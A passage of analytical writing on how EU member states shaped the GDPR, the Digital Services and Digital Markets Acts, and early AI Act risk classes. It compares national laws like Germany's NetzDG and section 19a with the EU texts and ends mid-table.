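The negotiations took five years. In October 1993, Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark still wanted to rely on Convention 108 alone, while France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Luxembourg generally favoured stricter rules. Britain abstained in the Council's final vote. The directive contained so many exceptions that governments could keep most of the differences between their laws. France, which had one of the most extensive systems of privacy regulation, persuaded the others to remove the Commission's general power to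 write detailed rules under the directive.

The directive required every member state to have a data protection law and an independent authority. It brought the authorities together in an advisory body called the Article 29 Working Party. It also restricted transfers to countries outside the EU without adequate protection, much as CNIL had restricted transfers to Italy. But as Rossi points out, this success meant that regulators could no longer threaten to stop data flows between member states, since all of them now had a common data protection law.

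### The GDPR in the Council

In January 2012 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation. As Schwartz argued in *EU US Privacy Collision* (2013), the proposal would also move power from the network of national regulators to the Commission. Its most contested element was the "one-stop shop", under which a company operating in several countries would answer mainly to a "lead authority", the regulator in the country of its main establishment.

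The Council needed more than three years to agree on its position. The table is based on Jančiūtė's account. In a partial general approach, governments agree on some chapters of a bill but can reopen them until they have settled the rest.

| Period | Presidency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2012 | Cyprus | Council signalled that duties should depend more on risk |
| First half of 2013 | Ireland | No agreement on the first four chapters, despite 30 meetings |
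| Second half of 2013 | Lithuania | Talks on the one-stop shop stalled |
| First half of 2014 | Greece | Partial general approach on transfers outside the EU |
| Second half of 2014 | Italy | Partial general approaches on companies' duties and on the public sector |
| First half of 2015 | Latvia | Partial general approach on the one-stop shop and basic principles in March, full general approach in June |
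| Second half of 2015 | Luxembourg | Deal with Parliament in December |

Ireland's presidency shows the limits of scheduling power. The Irish government called the bill a key priority and gave it a lot of meeting time, but too many governments were not yet ready to commit. The Lithuanian presidency concentrated on the one-stop shop. Towards the end of its term, the Council's own lawyers advised that the one-stop shop would make it too hard for people to seek a remedy close to home. Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, complained that governments were turning the mechanism into "an empty shell".

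An EU official interviewed by Jančiūtė said the real search for a compromise began in June 2014. France and Germany had taken about two years to form their positions, and they settled their differences over the one-stop shop around the end of 2014. Italy and Latvia therefore chaired the talks when agreement had become possible. *Thank Latvia council gets past objections for GDPR general approach* (2015), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, credits the Latvian presidency with the result. Latvia probably deserves credit for concluding the talks, but it could hardly have done so in 2013.

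The presidencies also had some choice over where to negotiate. In the working party, delegates mostly travelled from their capitals and read out formal positions in their own languages. Some presidencies moved talks to the justice counsellors, diplomats based in Brussels who knew one another, could meet more easily and worked only in English. This helped speed up the negotiations.

Ministers adopted the general approach on 15 June 2015. In the Council of the European Union's *Data Protection* (2015), Dzintars Rasnačs, the Latvian justice minister, welcomed a compromise after more than three years of negotiations. The compromise text had almost 650 footnotes, many of which recorded governments' reservations. The first trilogue followed on 24 June.

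### What Germany, Britain and Ireland wanted

Chancellor Angela Merkel had insisted that the EU regulation meet Germany's high standards. But in early 2015, German amendments in the Council surprised other countries, The Irish Times reported in *Germany double-dealing over data legislation, say negotiators*. Alexander Dix, Berlin's data protection commissioner, saw a gap between what German officials said and what was happening in the working group.

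Germany wanted to keep the public sector out of the regulation, because German law treats public bodies and companies separately. It also wanted looser limits on reusing data for new purposes and worried that the rules would hamper direct marketing and credit information services. According to The Irish Times' *Is data privacy in the EU facing a red alert situation?*, Germany's proposals would have let companies share data without consent with third parties that believed they had a legitimate interest in it. Jančiūtė's interviewees attributed the German position partly to the conservative-led interior ministry and partly to the federal states, which did not want to give up powers to the EU.

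Britain preferred a directive, which would have left it more room in national law, and tried to delay the regulation. It also opposed parts of the bill, including the "right to be forgotten" and the duty to report data breaches. During the negotiations, British politicians were arguing about leaving the EU. Because Britain objected so consistently, other governments and even presidencies put less effort into accommodating it. It later softened its opposition, partly because businesses favoured a single regulation.

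Ireland hosted the European operations of Google, Facebook, Apple and other large technology companies. As chair in 2013, it produced a draft that relaxed the rules on consent, treated direct marketing as a legitimate interest for using personal data, and relied more on self-regulation. Unlike Britain, Ireland wanted the law passed quickly.

The campaign group LobbyPlag studied 11,000 pages of confidential Council papers and judged that 132 of 151 changes by member states lowered privacy protection, and that 40 went below the level of the 1995 directive, EUobserver reported. The Irish Times' *Ireland accused of weakening data rules* reported that LobbyPlag ranked Germany worst, followed by Britain and Ireland. In its view, 49 of Britain's 51 changes weakened privacy, and only one of Ireland's 34 improved it. LobbyPlag campaigns for privacy and decided for itself what counted as a weakening,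 and its count gives small changes of wording as much weight as large ones. The figures are therefore better evidence that these governments were pushing for weaker protection than of how much weaker they wanted it to be.

None of the three got everything it wanted. Germany had to accept that the regulation would cover the public sector, but governments won the right to adapt the rules there. Britain did not get a directive, although seven other countries had also preferred one in 2013. The final regulation has almost 50 clauses that allow national rules, so Britain and its allies got part of what a directive would have given them.

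### Parliament and the Snowden disclosures

In May 2013 Parliament also seemed likely to weaken the bill. Its members had tabled thousands of amendments, many of which favoured business. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green responsible for drafting Parliament's position as rapporteur, feared that Parliament would water down existing law.

In June 2013, newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. They described how American intelligence collected data from companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers from the EU's five largest countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. He argues that business influence falls when the public pays attention, and that Snowden's disclosures therefore led Parliament to change its position. In *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience,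 and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, Newman (2016) likewise argues that rising public attention curbs business power in the EU, because leaders want to protect their legitimacy.

The lead committee adopted Albrecht's compromise in October 2013 with almost no opposition, and he told *Time* magazine that the speed of agreement on his amendments had surprised everybody. In March 2014, 621 members of the full Parliament voted for the text, about 95% of those voting. This vote also protected the bill from the elections in May. The new Parliament could have started again, but in July its committee took the existing position as its basis.

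Rossi's explanation fits Parliament much better than the Council. Governments saw the same headlines at the same time, and Jančiūtė reports that the disclosures and Parliament's votes pushed them to take the file seriously. Yet in 2015 they adopted a text with weaker protections than the Commission had proposed. Much of the difference may be because members of Parliament were facing an election and voting in public, while national officials negotiated mostly in private.

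Albrecht also influenced the result. Parliament's rules had let his small political group take charge of the bill, and he used that role to build a majority far larger than his party. In the final talks he faced a Luxembourg justice minister who was also a Green and whose government's position was already close to that of privacy groups.

The most disputed clause in the Council's text would have let a company use data for a purpose incompatible with the original one if the company's interests outweighed those of the person concerned. This was close to what Germany had wanted, but the clause was dropped in the trilogue. Jančiūtė attributes its removal partly to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, which requires data to be processed for specified purposes.

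The Commission had proposed a maximum fine of 2% of a company's worldwide turnover and Parliament 5%, and the final figure was 4%. The Council got more of what it wanted on the duty to report data breaches. Governments approved the law in April 2016. Only Austria voted against it, because it considered some of the protections weaker than those in its own law.

### Governments or their regulators?

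National laws came before the 1995 directive. The documents show more about regulators than about governments. In 1989, CNIL and its counterparts set out what they wanted, and French officials appear to have accepted the principles of the regulators' joint declaration on Schengen. CNIL's papers show what the regulators demanded and whom they addressed, but not what the Commission's drafters did with those demands. The regulators asked for an independent authority in every country and a restriction on transfers to countries with poor protection, and both became law.

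Without the regulators, the EU would probably still have passed a data protection law in the 1990s. The Commission had raised the possibility in 1981, and once the Schengen countries were sharing police files, they would soon have noticed that Belgium had no rules. The regulators most likely led the EU to pass the law sooner. They may also have strengthened it, although the northern governments would have been content with a much weaker law.

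By 2012 the regulators could no longer stop data flows within the EU and could only advise on the new regulation. They were still hard to separate from governments, because some national authorities chaired or strongly influenced their country's delegation in the Council's working party. Others publicly disagreed with their governments. German regulators published their own *Key data protection points for the trilogue* (2015) while their government was defending the Council's text.

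The regulators nevertheless came out of the negotiations stronger. Governments deleted most of the Commission's proposed powers to write detailed rules, and replaced the Article 29 Working Party with a European Data Protection Board that can make binding decisions. Many governments preferred a board of national authorities to a more powerful Commission, so the outcome does not show that the regulators won these gains themselves.

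### The data protection officer and the lead authority

The GDPR's clearest borrowing from national law is the data protection officer, a person inside an organisation who checks that it follows the rules. West Germany's 1977 law required companies to appoint one if at least five employees regularly worked on automated processing of personal data. The officer reported directly to management, took no instructions on how to do the job and could not be penalised for doing it. The 1995 directive let other countries adopt this model by allowing them to exempt companies with such an officer from notifying the authority.

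The GDPR makes the officer compulsory for public bodies and for companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. It also repeats the three German safeguards almost exactly. An internal compliance officer is an obvious idea, but drafters would be less likely to arrive at the same safeguards independently. The Commission proposed a compulsory officer and Parliament insisted on one, so the influence did not depend on the Council, whose text let each country decide whether to require one. Without the German law, the regulation might well have included some kind of internal control, but probably not this office.

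The lead authority rule came from the Commission's proposal and has no comparable national source, since one country's law cannot divide work among the authorities of 27 others. National governments then changed it. CNIL criticised the original version in 2012, and France proposed that all the authorities concerned should decide jointly. Germany proposed a single EU agency. The Council accepted neither plan, but it gave local authorities a larger say and let the new board settle disputes, as Belgium, Germany, Italy, Poland and Portugal had suggested. Even without French pressure, other governments would probably have insisted on some role for their own regulators, since Britain, Germany and Belgium also objected to losing control over foreign technology companies.

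The rule has given Ireland more influence over the GDPR in practice than it had over the text. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its small national authority leads the supervision of much of the industry. In April 2021 the Hamburg regulator moved to block WhatsApp from sharing more data with Facebook, and Meyer (2021), in *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook*, described European regulators as losing patience with Irish enforcement. In September 2025 Ireland chose Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Facebook's parent company Meta, as a data protection commissioner (Eunews, 2025). The EU is now negotiating amendments to the GDPR, but a country that hosts the companies can shape how the law works without amending it.

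## Germany's platform laws and the EU's Digital Services and Digital Markets Acts

In 2022 the EU adopted two laws on online platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how online services must handle illegal content and the risks that their own systems create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits what the largest platforms may do to competitors and to the businesses that depend on them. Germany's own law on illegal content was more than three years old when the Commission proposed both EU acts in December 2020, and the German parliament passed its law on large platforms' market power a month later. Commission papers released under freedom of information rules show in some detail how officials in Brussels reacted to the German law on illegal content.

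### A voluntary code and its failure

In 2015 Germany took in large numbers of refugees, and racist abuse of them spread on social networks. Heiko Maas, the justice minister, complained to Facebook that it was leaving illegal posts online. In September he announced a task force of officials, companies and campaign groups. Gorwa, who interviewed more than thirty people involved, reports that the task force met four times and published five pages of commitments on 15 December. Under these commitments, Facebook, Google and Twitter would judge reported posts by German law as well as by their own rules, deal with most of them within 24 hours and make reporting easier. No company signed the document, and it contained no penalties.

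The government then asked jugendschutz.net, a publicly funded child protection body, to report illegal posts and count how many the platforms deleted. In July 2016 Twitter deleted about 1%, YouTube 10% and Facebook 46%. In a second test in early 2017, Twitter deleted 1%, YouTube 90% and Facebook 39%, according to the European Commission's *Zákon o zlepšení prosazování práva na sociálních sítích* (2017), the Czech version of Germany's notification. By this measure, YouTube improved greatly without a law.

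The measure was poor because the testers were not lawyers, had no proper sampling plan and kept no copies of what they reported, so nobody could check afterwards whether the posts were illegal. The government still treated the figures as proof that voluntary rules had failed. The far-right AfD had done well in state elections, Donald Trump's victory had raised fears about false news, and Germany was to vote in September 2017. One policymaker told Gorwa that the debate inside the governing parties came down to "who rules — the German government, or Facebook".

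Maas had first threatened Facebook with EU rules. That would have meant reopening the E-Commerce Directive, the EU's basic law on online services since 2000, and the Commission had said publicly that it would not do so. The directive protects a platform from liability for its users' illegal posts as long as the platform does not know about them and removes them "expeditiously" once it does. It also contains the country-of-origin principle, under which an online service is governed mainly by the law of the member state where it is established, which for most large American platforms is Ireland.

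### What the German law required

Maas presented his draft on 14 March 2017. The Network Enforcement Act, usually known by its German abbreviation NetzDG, applied to profit-making social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. It created no new speech offences. It listed existing ones, such as incitement to hatred and defamation, and told networks how to deal with complaints about them:

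- run a complaints procedure that users can easily find;
- remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint;
- remove other unlawful posts within seven days, with extra time if the facts are disputed or the network refers the case to a recognised self-regulation body;
- publish a report on complaints and decisions every six months;
- name a person in Germany who can receive legal papers.

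Germany could fine individuals up to €5 million and companies up to €50 million for failing to run an effective complaints system, so the law targeted companies' procedures more than any single post.

Critics objected that the law punished networks for deleting too little but not for deleting too much. The industry association Bitkom predicted a "deletion orgy". Press freedom groups added that private companies would decide questions that belong to the courts.

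### Why nobody stopped the draft

Germany notified the draft to the Commission on 27 March 2017, which started a standstill until 28 June. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, would meet on 30 June for the last time before the election. Unfinished German bills lapse at an election, so the bill would have lapsed if the standstill had been extended by even one month.

Commission officials considered stopping the German draft. According to an internal email of 3 April that Gorwa obtained, the department for digital policy had told the German authorities that it planned its own rules on the subject, "with a different approach" from Germany's. He interprets this as keeping a veto available. But the 12-month block was hardly an option, because in 2017 the Commission had presented no proposal on social networks in general. Its closest proposal, from May 2016, covered video-sharing platforms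 as part of a revision of the directive on audiovisual media. The European Commission's *Notification TRIS 2017/127/D* (2017), a partly redacted assessment of the German draft, describes the overlap between the draft and that proposal as partial. A block on that basis would have been hard to defend for written posts.

The Commission could more simply have issued a detailed opinion, which would have extended the standstill past the Bundestag's last sitting, and it had good grounds for doing so. The E-Commerce Directive lets a country restrict a service based in another member state only through measures against "a given" service, and only after asking the home country to act. Germany argued that its law fell within this exception. Spindler, in *Internet Intermediary Liability Reloaded*, answered that the exception covers individual cases and cannot justify a general law for a whole class of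 companies. He wrote his opinion for an industry association, but Commission guidance from 2003 had taken the same view. One Commission official told Gorwa it was obvious to everyone following the debate that the law "had major issues under European law".

The matter reached the commissioners' private offices on 23 May. Andrus Ansip, the vice-president responsible for the digital single market, wanted to send Germany a political letter setting out the main concerns. Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, First Vice-President Frans Timmermans and Justice Commissioner Věra Jourová declined to sign it. Officials later gave Gorwa three reasons:

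- An objection in an election year would have looked like a defeat for Maas and his party, the Social Democrats.
- Hate speech is a sensitive subject in Germany for historical reasons, and German politicians and officials pressed the Commission to treat it as a domestic matter.
- The Commission had no alternative to offer except its voluntary code of conduct on hate speech, agreed with the companies in 2016, which German negotiators already considered ineffective.

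The email about the meeting supports the account of who refused, but the claims about motives rely on interviews. *Member state comments on NetzDG* (Gorwa, 2020) includes correspondence showing that the Commission's Legal Service has refused to release its own assessment.

The commissioners' reluctance was easier to sustain because their staff liked some of the draft. The European Commission assessment found the German law and the Commission's own code "broadly coherent" in their objective, since both were meant to make companies judge complaints quickly and according to the law. It also welcomed the German transparency rules, but warned that national solutions could fragment the single market and harm innovation.

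Any other government could also have stopped the bill with a detailed opinion. Italy and Sweden sent only comments, which did not delay it. A large member state can evidently pass a law that many officials consider incompatible with EU law if nobody wants to be the one to object.

Germany made concessions after the Commission raised its concerns in private letters, which it has not released. On 27 June the governing parties presented a revised bill that excluded messaging services, removed offences such as insulting the federal president, and dropped the duty to search for and delete copies of an illegal post. The Commission's assessment had noted that its own code contained no similar duty. It had also questioned a requirement to store deleted posts in Germany, and the final law let companies store them anywhere in the EU. At this stage, then, the Commission mainly influenced Germany, rather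 than the reverse.

Because of the standstill, the law also lacked a rule protecting users whose lawful posts were deleted. Johannes Fechner, the Social Democrats' legal spokesman, said afterwards that his party would have liked one. A new duty on companies would have required another notification and three more months of waiting. The Bundestag passed the law on 30 June after a 45-minute debate.

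### France and Austria follow

Laetitia Avia, a member of the French parliament, introduced a bill against online hate in March 2019. It closely followed the German law, according to Lewis's *The NetzDG and the Avia Law* (2023). This time other Europeans objected. The Czech Republic issued a detailed opinion and the Commission formally asked France to wait, according to EDRi's *France's law on hate speech gets a thumbs down* (2019). In its letter, the Commission cited the country-of-origin principle, the liability rules and the directive's ban on general monitoring. The French Senate's *French Bill on combating hate content on the internet* (2019) adds that the Commission pointed to EU legislation already under way. By then Ursula von der Leyen, the new Commission president, had promised a Digital Services Act, so the Commission could offer an EU-wide alternative, which it had lacked in 2017.

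France passed the bill in May 2020 anyway. On 18 June the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down its core in *Décision n° 2020-801 DC* (2020). Any user could trigger the duty to delete by reporting a post, with no judge involved. The platform then had 24 hours to check the post against a long list of offences, some of which depend on context. Each wrong decision to leave a post online could bring a criminal fine of €250,000, and the law gave no clear defence to a platform swamped by reports. The Conseil reasoned that platforms would therefore delete whatever users reported, lawful or not, and found this restriction of free expression disproportionate.

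The Conseil also rejected a rule that gave websites one hour to remove terrorist or child abuse material when officials demanded it, because the websites would have had no time to get a ruling from a judge. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the only provisions left were an observatory of online hate, a specialised prosecution office and a simpler reporting procedure.

Lewis attributes the different fates of the two laws to France's broader protection of free speech, but the laws also differed in design. Germany allowed seven days for difficult cases and fined companies for bad procedures, while France allowed one day for everything and threatened a penalty for each post. The Conseil objected to these features of the French law, so its decision does not necessarily condemn the German model. A few months later the French government was supporting stronger EU rules. In *Commentaires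 des autorités françaises* (2020), sent to the Commission while it prepared the DSA, the French authorities agreed that the directive of 2000 had not kept up with the spread of illegal content.

Austria copied the German deadlines almost exactly. Its Communication Platforms Act required platforms to remove clearly illegal content within 24 hours and other illegal content within seven days, with fines of up to €10 million. The Commission received the draft on 1 September 2020 and the standstill ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Návrh spolkového zákona o opatřeniach na ochranu uživatelů na komunikačních platformách* (2020). CMS Law-Now's *Communication platforms face new obligations and high fines in Austria* (2021) reports that the Commission complained about the cost to platforms based elsewhere and asked why Austria was legislating while the DSA was in preparation.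 But the Commission published the DSA proposal on 15 December, 13 days after the standstill expired. If it had done so two weeks earlier, it could probably have blocked the Austrian draft for a year, as it did with Austria's social media age limit in 2026.

### The Google Ireland judgment

Google, Meta and TikTok, which all have their European base in Ireland, refused to accept that the Austrian law applied to them. According to Fasel's *Is the Digital Services Act Here to Protect Users?*, the Austrian regulator designated the three companies as covered by the law in 2021, and a federal court agreed that fighting hatred justified an exception to the country-of-origin principle. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court was less sure, and in May 2022 it asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception for measures against "a given" service could cover a general law.

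On 9 November 2023, in case C-376/22, *Google Ireland and Others*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a member state may not impose general and abstract duties on every provider of a type of service from other member states. It may take specific measures against a particular service, under strict conditions. The court's *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023) explains that otherwise Austria would be encroaching on Ireland's power to regulate companies based there, and platforms would face a different law in each country.

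Spindler had argued much the same about the German law six years earlier. The reasoning applies equally to the main duties of the NetzDG, although nobody brought that law before the EU court. In March 2022 the administrative court in Cologne had already reached a similar conclusion about a later addition to the law, holding that Google and Meta did not have to report suspected crimes to the federal police.

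The judgment limits what a government can achieve by legislating first. Germany's law counted as a European precedent partly because Facebook, YouTube and Twitter complied with most of it while its legality was in doubt. A government that passed a similar law after 2023 could expect companies based in Ireland to ignore it and win in court. Ireland was the only member state that could have imposed general duties of this kind on them, and it had little reason to legislate first.

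Fasel argues that by defeating Austria, the companies helped the Commission clear away national laws that would have competed with the DSA. He doubts the Commission's claim that the DSA breaks with corporate power, since it keeps the liability protection of the old directive. The companies and the Commission did have a common interest, and as early as June 2017 Facebook's chief Brussels lobbyist had urged Commission officials to get the German draft changed. But the judgment came a year after the EU adopted the DSA, so it cannot have influenced the text.

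### The German law and the DSA, clause by clause

The table compares the NetzDG, including its 2021 amendments, with the DSA as adopted.

| Subject | German law | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Social networks with over 2 million users in Germany | Online intermediaries of all kinds, with extra duties above 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Illegal content | A list of German criminal offences | Anything illegal under EU law or a member state's law |
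| Complaints channel | Required | Required for all hosting services |
| Time to decide | 24 hours or seven days | No fixed deadline; decisions must be timely, diligent, objective and not arbitrary |
| Reports | Every six months | Every year, or every six months for the largest platforms |
| Representative | One in Germany | One in the EU for companies with no base there, plus contact points for authorities and users |
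| Appeals against deletion | Added in 2021 | Internal complaints procedure and outside dispute bodies |
| Suspected crimes | Report listed offences to police, added in 2021 | Report suspected threats to life or safety |
| Maximum fine | €50 million | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Like the German law, the DSA requires a complaints channel, public reports and a legal representative. But it dropped the German law's most distinctive features, the list of offences and the fixed deadlines. A separate 2021 EU regulation requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour, but only when an authority orders it. The DSA sets no such deadline for complaints from ordinary users, where the platform has to judge for itself whether a post is illegal.

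Much of the DSA had no counterpart in German law. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, such as effects on elections or minors. They must pay for an independent audit every year, offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data. All platforms must act against people who repeatedly post illegal content or file abusive complaints.

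The overlap is weaker evidence of German influence because the Commission had its own plan. The European Commission assessment of 2017 lists what its planned guidance for platforms would cover: the quality of complaints, the right to contest a deletion, reporting, consulting third parties, dispute resolution, coordination with authorities, and measures against repeat offenders and abusive complaints. Nearly every item reappears in the DSA. The German law of 2017 covered only some of them, and Fechner regretted that it lacked a right to contest a deletion. When Germany added an appeals procedure in 2021, the Commission's proposal already contained one.

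The list came after the German draft of March 2017, and German officials had been talking to the Commission for months, so some exchange of ideas is likely. However, the Commission's voluntary code of 2016 already contained the principle of quick review under the law.

The German idea of penalising bad systems instead of single wrong decisions is more likely to have influenced the DSA, which does the same on a larger scale. But in May 2019 an expert report commissioned by the French government also recommended supervising platforms' systems, and a month earlier the United Kingdom had proposed a legal duty of care for platforms. The Commission could have taken the idea from any of the three countries.

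The German law gave the Commission experience and data. To argue for the DSA, the Commission estimated what different national rules would cost platforms, based on spending that companies had reported under the German law. It estimated that a small company would pay between €31,000 and €15 million a year, depending on how many countries it served and how many complaints it received. The Commission also learned from a failure of the German law, under which each company counted complaints in its own way. As a result, Twitter reported almost 130,000 complaints per million users and Facebook only 17. Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for an incomplete report. The DSA lets the Commission prescribe a common format for companies' reports.

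The German, French and Austrian laws also gave the Commission the legal case for a single EU law under Article 114, since Germany's was in force, France's had failed in court and Austria's was about to take effect. Without the German law, France and Austria would have had no model to follow, and the Commission would probably have relied on guidance and voluntary codes for longer. It would very likely still have proposed something, since it had promised new rules in 2019, before the French and Austrian laws existed. Germany can therefore plausibly claim to have sped up the EU law, but it has a much weaker claim to have shaped the content. The DSA took full effect in February 2024, and as Fasel notes, Germany's NetzDG is no longer in force.

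### Section 19a and the Digital Markets Act

Germany's second platform law is section 19a of its competition act, which the Bundestag passed on 14 January 2021. Under ordinary competition law, an authority must prove that a company dominates a particular market and abused its position there. Cases against technology companies took many years, and by the end the company had often won the market. Section 19a and the DMA are both meant to let authorities act earlier, but they work differently.

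| Question | Section 19a | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Germany's Federal Cartel Office | The European Commission |
| Which companies? | Those with "paramount significance for competition across markets", judged case by case | "Gatekeepers", presumed from size and user numbers |
| When do the duties apply? | After the office prohibits a listed practice for that company | Automatically, six months after designation |
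| Can the company justify its conduct? | Yes, but it must prove the justification | Only in narrow exceptions |

Under section 19a, the Federal Cartel Office first considers factors such as a company's financial strength, its access to data and how far other businesses depend on it. A finding of paramount significance lasts five years and allows the office to forbid particular practices, such as favouring the company's own services in search results. The office has made this finding for Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

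The DMA depends on numbers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has:

- European turnover of at least €7.5 billion a year, or a market value of at least €75 billion;
- a service such as a search engine or app store with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU;
- at least 10,000 business users of that service a year.

Once the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper, the Digital Markets Act's duties apply without a separate decision on each practice. The German authority can fit its orders to the company, while the Commission can act against all gatekeepers at once.

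### What the dates can't show

Whether Germany or the EU came first depends on which versions of the two laws one compares. The German economy ministry published a draft of section 19a in January 2020, 11 months before the European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Markets Act* (2020), on 15 December 2020. The Bundestag voted a month after that proposal, but Germany finished its law well over a year before the EU adopted the DMA in 2022.

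Each side also knew about the other's work. In a German-language letter of 2020 about media pluralism, the European Commission (2020) announced the DSA and said it would examine whether gatekeeper platforms needed new rules set in advance. The German government and the Commission were therefore drafting in public during the same months, after reading many of the same reports.

Heike Schweitzer, a German competition lawyer, co-wrote a report on digital competition for the Commission in April 2019. She also co-chaired the German government's expert commission on competition law, which in September 2019 recommended an EU regulation to stop dominant platforms from favouring their own services. This recommendation is probably the German government's best claim to have influenced the DMA, and it is unrelated to section 19a. But a British expert panel had already recommended a code of conduct for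 powerful platforms in March 2019, and the Commission already knew about self-preferencing from its own case against Google, which it fined in 2017.

The DMA did not adopt the distinctive features of section 19a, which are the individual assessment of each company and the chance for it to justify its conduct. One clause of the DMA does have a recognisable German origin. It forbids gatekeepers to combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. In February 2019, the Federal Cartel Office had ordered Facebook to stop doing exactly this, an unusual decision that attracted attention across Europe. It acted under the old competition law, two years before section 19a. As in data protection, the clearest borrowing came from a national regulator's work, not from the German government's new law.

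### How the German competition law survived

In May 2021, ministers for economic and digital policy from Germany, France and the Netherlands published a joint paper on strengthening the DMA. They wanted tighter control of large platforms' purchases of small but promising rivals, a bigger role for national authorities, and room for national competition rules that go further than the DMA. The last two requests would protect Germany's Federal Cartel Office and its new powers.

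The ministers got part of what they wanted. The final DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned takeovers in the digital sector, as the Commission had proposed, and also lets national authorities use that information to ask for a review. National authorities may investigate possible breaches of the DMA, but only the Commission can rule on them.

The DMA forbids member states to impose further duties on gatekeepers for the purpose of keeping digital markets open and fair, but it exempts national competition rules on the conduct of single companies if they impose additional obligations. This exemption, which protects section 19a, was already in the Commission's proposal, so the joint paper can't have created it. At most, the three governments helped to keep it in the text. The exemption follows an older principle of EU competition law, which since 2004 has let countries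 apply stricter rules than the EU's own to the conduct of a single company.

The Federal Cartel Office uses section 19a mainly where the DMA does not reach. In October 2023, for example, Google promised the office to give users more choice over how it combines their data in more than 25 services that the Commission had not designated under the DMA. National authorities may not contradict a Commission decision, so the German law can only add to the European one. The NetzDG could not add to EU law in the same way, because the DSA aims to replace national rules on the same subject.

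### France closes both acts

France, which had made both acts a priority, took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2022. It reached a deal with Parliament on the DMA on 24 March and on the DSA on 23 April, the day before President Emmanuel Macron's re-election runoff. The negotiations on each act took less than three months, compared with six for the GDPR.

Most of the groundwork was done before France took over the Council presidency. Governments had adopted their general approach on both acts on 25 November 2021, under Slovenia's presidency. Parliament adopted its position on the DMA in December and voted on the DSA on 20 January 2022, so France could not have concluded either act much earlier than it did. Nearly every government and all the large groups in Parliament wanted both bills to pass. The Commission was also eager for a result, and Thierry Breton, one of the two commissioners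 mainly responsible, was French.

France did control how much time its officials spent on each file. It ran the two sets of talks side by side while redrafting parts of the AI Act, which was still far from agreement. But the election gave it a deadline that the other institutions knew about, and this can weaken a chair's position. Parliament won several of its demands, including a duty on the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones on request and a ban on advertising that targets minors by profiling them. The turnover threshold for gatekeepers also rose from €6.5 billion in the proposal to €7.5 billion, partway to the €8 billion that Parliament had asked for.

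There is little sign that France used its Council presidency to rewrite the text in its own favour. In 2021 it had argued that countries where users live should have more power over platforms based elsewhere; a lack of such power had undermined the Avia law. The Council instead kept the country-of-origin principle and gave the Commission the leading role in supervising the largest platforms, and the final DSA did the same. The most notable late addition was a power for the Commission to require the largest platforms to respond to a crisis such as a war. The Commission pressed for this after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and it was in neither the Council's nor Parliament's original position. The addition was not a French project, but it shows that new content can still enter a law in the last weeks of a trilogue.

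If France had been slower, the Czech Republic would have taken over two nearly finished texts in July 2022, almost two years before the European elections, and would probably have finished negotiating them by the end of the year. France's scheduling therefore most likely brought the two acts forward by a few months and gave Macron a result to show voters before the run-off.

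## Germany's Data Ethics Commission and the AI Act's risk classes

While France was finishing the two platform acts in early 2022, governments were also negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The AI Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. The Commission usually illustrates this with a pyramid, with a few banned uses at the tip and a broad base of systems with no special rules. Eighteen months before the proposal, an expert panel appointed by the German government had published a very similar pyramid. The panel had no votes in Brussels and drafted no law, so if its work shaped the AI Act, Germany gained a lot of influence through a report alone.

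### The panel and its report

Germany's governing parties promised a data ethics commission in their 2018 coalition agreement. The federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) on 18 July of that year and gave it one year to answer a list of questions about automated decisions, AI and data.

The panel had 16 members. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist, chaired it. Hansen (2021), herself a member, writes in *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* that the other members came from fields including law, philosophy, computer science, statistics and theology. The consumer federation vzbv, the industry federation BDI and the federal data protection commissioner each had a seat. So did Paul Nemitz, a senior official in the European Commission's justice department, so at least one person in Brussels knew the panel's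 thinking first-hand.

The commission's members met for at least two days every month, according to FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a journal for computer professionals. They worked on each passage until everyone could accept it, and Hansen notes that nobody dissented from any part. Industry and consumer representatives therefore signed the same text.

The Data Ethics Commission presented its report on 23 October 2019. Of its 75 recommendations, 40 concern algorithmic systems. According to the English summary, the commission treated AI as one kind of algorithmic system among many, because simpler software can raise the same ethical and legal questions.

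Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed ranking each system by its "criticality", or potential for harm, which depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Severity rises with the importance of the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society. Likelihood depends partly on how much of the decision the software makes and whether anyone can reverse the result. The same software can rank higher if the state or a company with market power operates it.

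The panel wanted the EU to put this scheme into a new regulation on algorithmic systems. More detailed EU and national laws would then apply the regulation to particular sectors. The panel did not suggest that Germany should legislate first.

The idea of five levels came partly from outside the panel. In January 2019, the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had sorted decision-making software into five risk classes in a study for vzbv, whose head sat on the panel.

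### Five levels and four classes

In the table, the panel's levels stand beside the nearest class in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021.

| Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | European Commission, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Level 5, untenable potential for harm: complete or partial ban | Unacceptable risk: ban on four practices, including social scoring by public authorities |
| Level 4, serious potential: as level 3, plus options such as a live link through which authorities can watch the system constantly | No separate class |
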